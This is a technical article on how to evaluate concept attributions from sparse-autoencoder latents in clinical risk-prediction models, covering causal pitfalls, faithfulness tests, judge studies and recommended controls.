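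Suppose pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma. It would kill 20% of patients with asthma under ordinary care, but they all go to intensive care, where it kills only 5%. An accurate model predicts a 5% risk of death for a patient with asthma. Removing an asthma concept raises the prediction to 10%, so asthma appears to be protective. If the hospital then used the predictions to send low-risk patients home, the risk for patients with asthma would rise from 5% to 20% or more.

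Severe illness explains the whole association in the palliative-care example. Here, asthma does affect the risk of death, but partly through the treatment it leads to, which reverses the sign of the association. The model correctly predicts outcomes for patients who receive the usual care, but not once someone uses its predictions to change that care.

Caruana and colleagues used models that show the effect of each input, so they could see the asthma pattern and remove it. Concept ablation could reveal a similar pattern in a neural network, which is a strong reason to use it. A doctor would still have to recognize that the pattern comes from the treatment, because the ablation result doesn't distinguish such a pattern from a real protective effect.

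### When a black box supports a claim about patients

*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2021) gives three requirements for drawing causal conclusions about the world from a prediction model: the model must predict well, researchers must have enough outside knowledge to draw a diagram of what causes what, and they must have a suitable way to display the model's behavior.

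Zhao and Hastie discuss the partial dependence plot. To compute it for the palliative-care code, a researcher sets the code to "present" for every patient, averages the predictions, and repeats this with the code set to "absent". Zhao and Hastie point out that the computer scientist Judea Pearl derived the same formula for estimating a causal effect from observational data. The formula estimates the code's effect on death if the model's other inputs satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion. These inputs must block every path by which a common cause could link the code to death, and none can be a consequence of the code.

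The criterion distinguishes two of the models for the palliative-care example. A perfect model given both the code and the severity of illness predicts 0.50 for severely ill patients and 0.05 for the rest, regardless of the code. Its average prediction is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14 whether the code is present for everyone or absent for everyone, so the difference is zero, which is the true effect. For the model given only the code, the averages are 0.41 with the code present and 0.07 with it absent. They differ because nothing blocks the path through severity.

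Discharge notes are poorly suited to estimating causal effects. They rarely contain everything that influenced a doctor's choice of treatment. They also describe the whole stay, so the latents that an ablation holds fixed include consequences of the condition as well as its causes. For a latent's attribution to be read as a causal effect, the latent's name must also be accurate and refer to something a doctor could change. Changing "acute kidney failure" could mean preventing it, treating it earlier or starting dialysis, and each could affect survival differently.

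Even a model that satisfies the conditions for one concept may not satisfy them for the others. A researcher chooses the other variables in a regression to estimate the effect of one exposure, but the paper then lists a coefficient for every variable, and readers take them all to be effects of the same kind. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) describes this mistake and is named after the table where epidemiology papers usually list regression estimates.

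Suppose kidney failure raises the risk of death by 9 percentage points, 3 directly and 6 by raising the level of potassium in the blood. A model that contains both variables and adds their effects on the risk gives kidney failure 3 points and high potassium 6. If nothing else is missing from the model, 6 is the full effect of high potassium, but 3 is only the part of kidney failure's effect that doesn't pass through potassium. Preventing the kidney failure would lower the risk by 9 points. A chart of concept attributions makes it easy to mistake a partial effect for a full one, because it ranks dozens of concepts from one model side by side. Removing only the kidney failure latent leaves the potassium latent in place, so the attribution for kidney failure excludes the effect through potassium.

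### How researchers word their claims

Mu and Chen write that clinical interpretability has to expose the internal concepts that "causally influence predictions". This is a claim about the model, and their comparison with exact ablations supports it reasonably well. But they motivate it by saying clinicians can't justify escalating life support or starting palliative care on the basis of an opaque alert. An explanation would have to do more than describe the model to justify such a decision. For example, if the alert went off mainly because the note already mentions palliative care, it would be no reason to start palliative care, because it would mainly reflect another clinician's earlier judgment.

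Hu and colleagues are more cautious in their appendices than in their introduction, which says that clinicians could see which concepts "drive predictions". In the appendices, they deny that a single latent shows clinical causality, and they say that their scoring of explanations doesn't certify the "causal correctness" of individual attributions. They also compare the highlighted codes with each patient's past and future diagnoses, and note that a match doesn't mean the code was causally responsible for the model's decision. With this last caveat they avoid a causal claim about the model, although their ablations could support one.

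The evidence can be much weaker without an intervention. *SAGE* (Lamane, Diab and colleagues, 2026), for example, explains models that predict survival from microscope images of tumors. Such a model divides each image into patches and gives each patch an attention weight. SAGE scores how closely the patches resemble each of 25 concepts, such as necrosis (dead tissue), and averages the scores, weighted by attention. It then correlates each concept's score with the model's predictions across patients. In one type of kidney cancer, the score for endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, had a correlation of 0.83 with longer predicted survival.

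Lamane and colleagues rightly call these associations "hypothesis-generating rather than causal". Since they don't remove any concept, the correlations don't even establish that a concept affects the model's output. For example, densely packed cells were associated with longer predicted survival, although dense packing can be a sign of fast-growing cancer. They found densely packed immune cells in sample patches, which could explain the association.

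Their abstract also mentions the potential to identify biomarkers. This doesn't contradict their caution, because a biomarker only has to predict an outcome, not cause it. But the correlations are with predicted survival, and the predictions are often poor. The models' average score for ranking pairs of patients was 0.625, where 0.5 is guessing, and their score for bladder cancer was only 0.53. A concept could correlate closely with such predictions and still be almost useless for predicting how long patients live.

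### How readers fill in the missing causes

Careful wording doesn't help if readers supply the missing causes themselves. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) use research on how people explain behavior to argue that readers do this. In their main example, a self-driving car crashes into a wall. The speed limit was 20 km/h, but debris on the camera made the software read the sign as 50, and at that speed a bump threw the car off the road. A full explanation includes what the software represented (a limit of 50), what caused that representation (the sign, the camera and the debris), and what affected the outcome without affecting the representation (the bump). They argue that if an explanation omits any of these, people may fill the gap with a wrong guess.

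A chart of concept attributions gives only part of the explanation for a prediction. It lists the concepts the model represented, such as "palliative care", and how much each affected the prediction. It usually omits which words in the note activated each latent, and it can't show why those words are associated with death among patients. A doctor already has plausible explanations for both, and seeing the concept's name makes her more likely to rely on them.

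People also tend to understand machines by analogy with human thought. Jacovi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ehsan and colleagues in which both computer science students and people without a background in AI attributed human-like thinking to an AI system from its explanations. The effect was stronger when the explanations were in ordinary language. Concept names are also in ordinary language, so it is plausible that clinicians would read an attribution as a medical reason, but the experiment didn't test that, and the rest of the argument is theoretical.

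Jacovi and colleagues recommend giving people the complete causal story and letting them explore contrasting cases. For the 71-year-old, the software could show the sentences that activated the kidney latent next to the change in the prediction from 12% to 8%. It could also let her doctor delete the code N17.9 and see the prediction fall to 9.2% rather than 8%. If the doctor then entered normal creatinine values from a later blood test, the prediction might fall further or hardly move, but the patient's actual chance of survival would depend on her kidneys and her treatment.

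## How such attributions have been tested

When the 71-year-old's doctor deletes N17.9 and reruns the model, she tests a claim about one patient's record. In published evaluations, researchers run similar tests on many patients, compare explanations with outside standards, change the model's internal numbers, or ask people which explanation they prefer. A good result on one test can provide no evidence for a claim that requires a different test.

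### Removing and keeping inputs

A standard test of faithfulness removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. This change is called comprehensiveness, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the change when only the highest-ranked inputs are kept, so lower is better.

Suppose a model predicts a 0.40 risk of death. Without the top 10%, 30% and 50% of the measurements, it predicts 0.34, 0.25 and 0.20, so comprehensiveness is 0.06, 0.15 and 0.20. With only the top 10%, it predicts 0.37, so sufficiency is 0.03. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is roughly the average comprehensiveness across the different fractions, here 0.137.

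Yeo and colleagues computed the AOPC for TI-SAE and several other methods, removing between 5% and 50% of the measurements. They converted TI-SAE's concept scores into scores for single measurements and replaced each removed measurement with the patient's nearest value for the same variable. The table gives averages over three outcomes and two datasets. Attention scores are the weights the network assigns to each measurement. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the input moves from typical values to the patient's own, and TSR rescales gradient scores in two steps, one of them for time.

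| Network | TI-SAE | Attention | Integrated gradients | TSR | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete transformer | 0.086 | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.063 | 0.002 |
| Same, with pretraining | 0.076 | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| BAT | 0.043 | – | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.006 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.071 | 0.007 |

TI-SAE has the highest score on four of the five networks. As described earlier, its lead mostly disappears with median values. When Yeo and colleagues deleted the measurements outright, TI-SAE came first on only two networks.

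On STraTS, it scored less than a quarter as much as TSR. Yeo and colleagues blame the way STraTS combines its layers. Most transformers add each layer's output to its input, but STraTS averages the two, which they think makes the vectors for different measurements too similar for TI-SAE to separate. They tested this by replacing the averaging with ordinary addition and normalization, then repeating the evaluation for deaths in one dataset:

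| Method | Original STraTS | Modified STraTS |
|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.015 | 0.044 |
| Attention | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.064 | 0.048 |
| TSR | 0.061 | 0.050 |

The change nearly closes the gap, which supports their explanation. But TI-SAE still finished behind all three competitors, and about a third of its improvement relative to the best one came from the competitors scoring lower.

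The gap on the original STraTS may also be larger than it appears. DynaMask, a method that learns which inputs to hide, has a published average of 0.034 there, but its detailed results for deaths and readmissions are 0.033, 0.204, 0.085 and 0.116. The other two results, for long stays, would have to be strongly negative to bring the average over all six down to 0.034. If they were zero or higher, DynaMask would average at least 0.073 and beat TSR.

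The sufficiency results are less consistent. For deaths in the older dataset, MIMIC-III, keeping only TI-SAE's top 10% of measurements left the discrete transformer's prediction almost unchanged, with a score of −0.004. Integrated gradients scored 0.164, worse than the 0.056 for a random 10%. The random sample probably did better because it resembles the whole record, while the top-ranked measurements are mostly unusual ones. In the newer dataset, MIMIC-IV, TI-SAE scored 0.048, only slightly better than the random sample, which again scored 0.056.

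### What the input test shows about concepts

All these tests change measurements in the record rather than the latents, so they check the claim about the record for whole groups of measurements at once. They show that TI-SAE can often find measurements that the prediction depends on, but a method can do that even if its concepts are meaningless.

Yeo and colleagues' own results are good evidence of this. They trained an ordinary SAE on the discrete transformer and gave it a modified selector and information about which variables were involved. It scored 0.155, slightly above TI-SAE's 0.149 on the same task. Yet the top ten latents for one patient were all active in every patient in the data, and their names contradicted one another, including "stable vital signs" and "hypotension requiring vasopressors" (blood pressure so low that the patient needs drugs to raise it).

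Dropping the penalty that keeps each TI-SAE latent within one clinical system improved the AOPC from 0.149 to 0.184. It also made the concepts harder to interpret, as the share of latents with at least two variables from the same system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%.

Much of TI-SAE's score comes from its selector, whose training loss resembles the test, giving it an advantage over methods not trained this way. With the trained selector, the AOPC ranged from 0.016 to 0.097 across the five networks. When Yeo and colleagues instead ranked the same latents by activation, it fell to between 0.006 and 0.037. Ranking by activation times gradient gave 0.014 to 0.035. These results are further evidence against choosing concepts by activation alone, though multiplying by the gradient helped less than one would expect from CAST's results.

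The selector scored only 0.038 when it was trained on the network's raw vectors without a dictionary. A dictionary therefore helps it find influential measurements, even if TI-SAE's particular structure isn't necessary.

### Comparing explanations with medical records

Another kind of test compares an explanation with something clinicians already consider important. Yeo and colleagues used SOFA, a score for the severity of failure in six organ systems. They checked whether each method scored measurements that indicated organ failure higher than those that didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and TI-SAE's average AUC was between 0.536 and 0.614 on the five networks. On the discrete transformer, its AUC ranged from 0.756 for deaths in MIMIC-III to 0.312 for long stays in MIMIC-IV, where TI-SAE favored the less severe measurements.

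A low score could mean the explanation is wrong or that it correctly describes a model that relies on something else. The comparison therefore doesn't test any of the three causal claims. Yeo and colleagues treat agreement with SOFA as necessary but not sufficient for clinical plausibility.

Hu and colleagues used a more elaborate comparison for ExtraCare's four groups of codes. They trained the model on primary care and family practice patients and adapted it to five kinds of specialized facilities, such as mental health clinics. They then scored every code in an explanation on two external measures.

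The first measure, patient relevance, is 1 if the code appears among the patient's past or future diagnoses and 0 otherwise. The other, facility specificity, compares how common the code is in the two settings:

D(c) = max(p_target − p_source, 0) / (p_target + p_source + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If 30% of patients in the specialized facility and 10% of primary care patients have a code, D is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. D is zero for a code that is no more common in the facility than in primary care.

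Three summary scores follow from these measures:

- **Label-axis difference:** the average relevance of codes with high label impact minus that of codes with low label impact.
- **Domain-axis difference:** the average facility specificity of codes with high domain sensitivity minus that of codes with low domain sensitivity.
- **Quadrant calibration error:** the average distance between each group's two averages and their ideal values.

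For example, codes with high label impact and low domain sensitivity would ideally have a relevance of 1 and a specificity of 0. ExtraCare's scores for this group averaged 0.76 and 0.23, a distance of √(0.24² + 0.23²) = 0.33 from the ideal. Averaging this with the distances for the other three groups gives the published error of 0.32.

| | Ordinary SAE | ExtraCare |
|---|---|---|
| Label-axis difference (higher is better) | 36% | 47% |
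| Domain-axis difference (higher is better) | 40% | 42% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 37% | 32% |

The improvement is substantial on the label axis but small on the domain axis. The group averages are also inconsistent with the two differences. Relevance averages at least 0.76 in both high-impact groups and at most 0.27 in both low-impact groups, so the label-axis difference should be at least 49%. By the same reasoning, the domain-axis difference should be at least 52%, well above the published 42%. Hu and colleagues may have averaged over facilities differently for different scores.

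The relevance measure is a bigger problem. It counts any diagnosis in the patient's past or future as relevant, so a plausible explanation can score well without being faithful to the model. For example, if a model predicted anxiety mainly from the clinic a patient visits, an explanation that listed her long-standing anxiety and high blood pressure would still get the highest relevance score, even if the model had used neither.

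ExtraCare's threshold adds to the problem. If removing an arbitrary latent lowers every logit by 0.4, a diagnosis with a predicted probability of 0.50 falls by 0.10 and passes the threshold, while one at 0.01 falls by 0.003 and doesn't. If the predictions are well calibrated, the diagnosis that passes is also 50 times as likely as the other to appear in the patient's future record. A meaningless latent could produce a large label-axis difference simply because the model predicts well.

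ExtraCare's 11-point gain over the ordinary SAE doesn't remove this doubt, because it could come from better concepts or from a difference in scoring. Hu and colleagues scored codes from parts of the reconstruction for the ordinary SAE, but from the changes after ablation for ExtraCare. Running the same ablations on random latents would show how much of the gain requires meaningful concepts.

### Changing the model's internal numbers

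Tests that alter the model's internal state are directly relevant to the claim about the model. The comparison of CAST's estimates with exact ablations comes closest to testing single attributions, because it removes one latent at a time. It measures how well the estimates predict the effect of ablation in those 30 notes, but it doesn't test whether the latents' names are accurate.

Hu and colleagues removed something else from ExtraCare, the remainder z. Besides the drop in accuracy described earlier, they published the effect on four codes in mental health facilities:

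| Code | Domain sensitivity | Probability before | Probability after | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I10, high blood pressure | Low | 0.312 | 0.329 | +0.08 |
| A31.1, a skin infection | Low | 0.086 | 0.094 | +0.10 |
| F41.9, unspecified anxiety | High | 0.274 | 0.208 | −0.36 |
| F41.1, generalized anxiety | High | 0.251 | 0.159 | −0.57 |

The probabilities of the codes marked as sensitive changed more, even when converted to logits, so their starting probabilities don't fully explain the difference. This is some evidence that z matters more for facility-specific codes, but four examples can't establish it. A control that removed a random vector of the same length from each patient's representation would make the test stronger. The test also doesn't remove any latent, so it doesn't validate latent 237 or any other named concept.

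Mu and Chen block whole groups of latents while CAST learns to predict death. They report that blocking the latents labelled as artifacts gives better predictions than ordinary fine-tuning of the same language models. They also train a version on notes with the artifacts deleted, to check whether simple editing would be enough.

The same setup can compare a model trained without a set of mortality-related latents to one trained without an equal number of artifact latents. Equal numbers matter because blocking more latents usually disturbs a network more. Matching the total size of the vectors removed would be better still, since one very active latent can outweigh dozens of weak ones. If accuracy falls only without the mortality-related latents, the two sets of labels must differ in something useful for prediction.

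Opposite results of this kind are much stronger evidence about groups of latents than about individual latents. If blocking 100 mortality-related latents lowers the AUC by 0.02, all 100 might contribute a little, or two might account for the whole drop. Labelling errors also matter less for a group. If 10 of the 100 names are wrong, the group comparison can still be correct, but a clinician who looks at one latent has a one in ten chance of reading a wrong name.

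Ablation tests how much a trained model depends on a concept. Blocking latents during training instead tests whether a model can learn to predict accurately without the blocked concepts, because the later layers can learn to use other information. Even if accuracy falls only slightly, a model trained with those concepts available might still depend on them heavily.

### What human and model judges prefer

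Hu and colleagues asked judges to compare explanations from ExtraCare and an ordinary SAE, with the methods' names hidden and the order randomized. A language model judged 300 cases and preferred ExtraCare in 68% of them. Two people with medical training judged 25 cases and preferred it in 64%.

The human result is weak evidence on its own. If 64% means 16 of the 25 cases, random guessing would do at least as well about 11% of the time. The language model's preference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but 300 judgments from one model can all share the same bias.

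The judges also scored the explanations on three criteria. The human judges gave ExtraCare 3.32 out of 4 and the ordinary SAE 2.36 for how well the four groups of codes matched their intended roles. They also rated ExtraCare's explanations more medically coherent (4.08 against 3.44 out of 5) and its groups easier to distinguish. These scores reflect how well an explanation is organized, as the judges had no way to check whether the model used the concepts.

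Yeo and colleagues had four clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, rate the names of 30 TI-SAE latents on a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). The clinicians' average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40. Agreement between pairs of clinicians was low to moderate, with a weighted kappa between 0.11 and 0.47. Six names got a rating of 2 or lower from at least one clinician. Some of these names gave a specific cause, such as "cardiogenic shock", when the latent's variables couldn't distinguish it from other kinds of shock.

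The clinicians saw the same variables, mortality figures and example patients as the language model that wrote the names, so their ratings are good evidence that the names fit those examples, but not that they fit other patients.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote two short accounts of the predicted risk for each of 50 patients, one based on TI-SAE's top five concepts and the other on the 75 measurements that integrated gradients ranked highest. GPT-4o and the four clinicians then chose between the two accounts. The table shows which one they thought was better at identifying clinical concepts.

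| Judge and material | TI-SAE preferred | Integrated gradients preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' majority, with concept names | 39 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-4o, with concept names | 33 | 15 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, names and descriptions removed | 24 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, names replaced by statistics from other patients | 31 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, measurements first summarized as concepts by a language model | 11 | 39 | 0 |

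TI-SAE's advantage almost vanished without the concept names, and it did clearly worse than the other method when a language model wrote concept summaries for that method too. Yeo and colleagues accept that most of the advantage came from the names, but point out that the names are based on evidence from many patients, which only a shared dictionary provides. This helps readers, but it doesn't make the attributions more faithful.

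The judges also rated "faithfulness", defined here as how well the prose matched the list of concepts or measurements behind it. The comparison did not test whether that list matched the model's computation. The clinicians' majority verdict was a tie for 42 of the 50 patients, and the other eight verdicts were split evenly. The clinicians often disagreed about individual cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.04 for clinical concepts and −0.06 for faithfulness.

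Claude received every patient's full table of measurements along with the explanation, so it could have written a convincing account from the table alone. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can write such an account from almost any source. Giving Claude five random concepts, or another patient's concepts, would show how much its account depends on the attribution.

### Controls that would make the results stronger

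Removing random latents is a simple control for single ablations. If removing the kidney failure latent lowers the 71-year-old's predicted risk by 4 percentage points, a researcher could also remove 200 other latents chosen at random, one at a time, scaling each subtracted vector to the same length. If 60 of them also changed the risk by at least 4 points, the drop would be weak evidence that the prediction depends on kidney failure in particular. If only two did, the kidney failure latent would have an unusually large effect for a vector of that length.

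Two of the earlier studies included similar controls. Wu and colleagues compared their latents with random directions, and Wesp and colleagues compared a trained network with an untrained one.

Retraining the dictionary tests whether an attribution depends on one training run. Yeo and colleagues retrained all of TI-SAE with three random seeds, and the AOPC stayed close to 0.140 (standard deviation 0.006). The concepts selected for each patient were much less stable. Different sets of concepts can therefore do equally well on the input test, so a high score is no reason to believe that a particular set is the right one.

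Researchers can edit patient records to test whether an attribution to a latent also holds for the record itself. For ExtraCare, a researcher could delete every anxiety code from each patient's history, rerun the model, and compare the change in its prediction with the change from ablating the latent called "anxiety". The two changes needn't be equal, since deleting codes affects several latents. But if they were unrelated across a few hundred patients, the latent's name would be misleading.

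Testing an attribution against a known correct answer requires simulated outcomes. Researchers could take real patient histories and replace the recorded outcomes with ones generated by a rule, such as a 30% risk after acute kidney failure and 5% otherwise. They would train a model on these outcomes, then delete the kidney codes to check that it had learned the rule and wasn't relying on related codes. A faithful method should give the kidney concept nearly all the credit. Mincu and colleagues used synthetic data in a similar way to test their concept influence score.

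A simulation can also test the claim about the patient if its rules specify what would happen with and without treatment, as they did in the palliative-care example. Real records never contain both outcomes for the same patient.

### Does each concept carry only its own effect?

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure whether concepts act separately. In its example, a bird classifier's "red plumage" concept is active for every cardinal, but the "crest" concept drives the prediction, so an explanation that credits red plumage is wrong even though it looks right.

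The CCW-Net method starts from a trained network and adds a new layer with one vector for each concept. People choose and label these concepts in advance, rather than discovering them as latents. A new prediction head takes only the concept vectors, so the network's input can affect its output only through them.

The independence criterion compares the effect of turning all the concepts on together with the sum of their effects when turned on one at a time. Its loss is the squared difference between the two. The earlier models with kidney failure and dialysis show how it works on the logit scale:

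| Model | Effect of each concept alone | Sum | Effect of both together | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Both are needed | 0 and 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Each adds 2 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Only in the last model can a reader treat the two attributions as separate shares of the prediction.

Rountree and colleagues also train for sufficiency, which here means that the separate effects of the active concepts add up to the correct output. (Yeo and colleagues use the same word for the change in a prediction when only some inputs remain.) An optional term makes every active concept contribute at least an equal share, so that one concept can't account for the whole output.

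Their necessity criterion is harder to apply to medicine. It is meant to stop absent concepts from influencing the prediction, so it replaces an absent concept with a version generated as if the concept were present and penalizes any change in the output. But if a clinical model uses kidney failure sensibly, adding it to a patient with healthy kidneys should raise her predicted risk, so the criterion could penalize a correct response.

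Rountree and colleagues tested CCW-Net on a flight simulator, a car-racing game and photographs of birds. They state that they measure how the model's own concepts affect its output, and that the results aren't claims about the inputs. The method is therefore relevant to the claim about the model, but evidence from clinical data is still needed.

The independence measure could be useful for SAE latents without the rest of the method. ExtraCare's linear head would pass automatically on the logit scale, but for CAST the measure could show which attributions depend on other concepts. But turning on one concept with all the others at zero represents a very unusual patient, so a researcher should also measure the effects around real patients' activations.

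### What a published attribution should state

A reader can judge an attribution much more easily if it comes with the following information:

- the predicted probability before and after ablation, in that order, and the change in the logit
- how the researchers chose the concept, and how many others they tested
- the replacement value, and whether they edited the original vector or a reconstruction
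- where the name came from, with examples of patients who have the condition but in whom the latent is inactive
- the effect of removing the concept together with those most correlated with it
- the effects of random directions of the same size, and of the matching latents in a retrained dictionary
- the effect of the corresponding edit to the record
- whether the claim is about the model, the record or the patient
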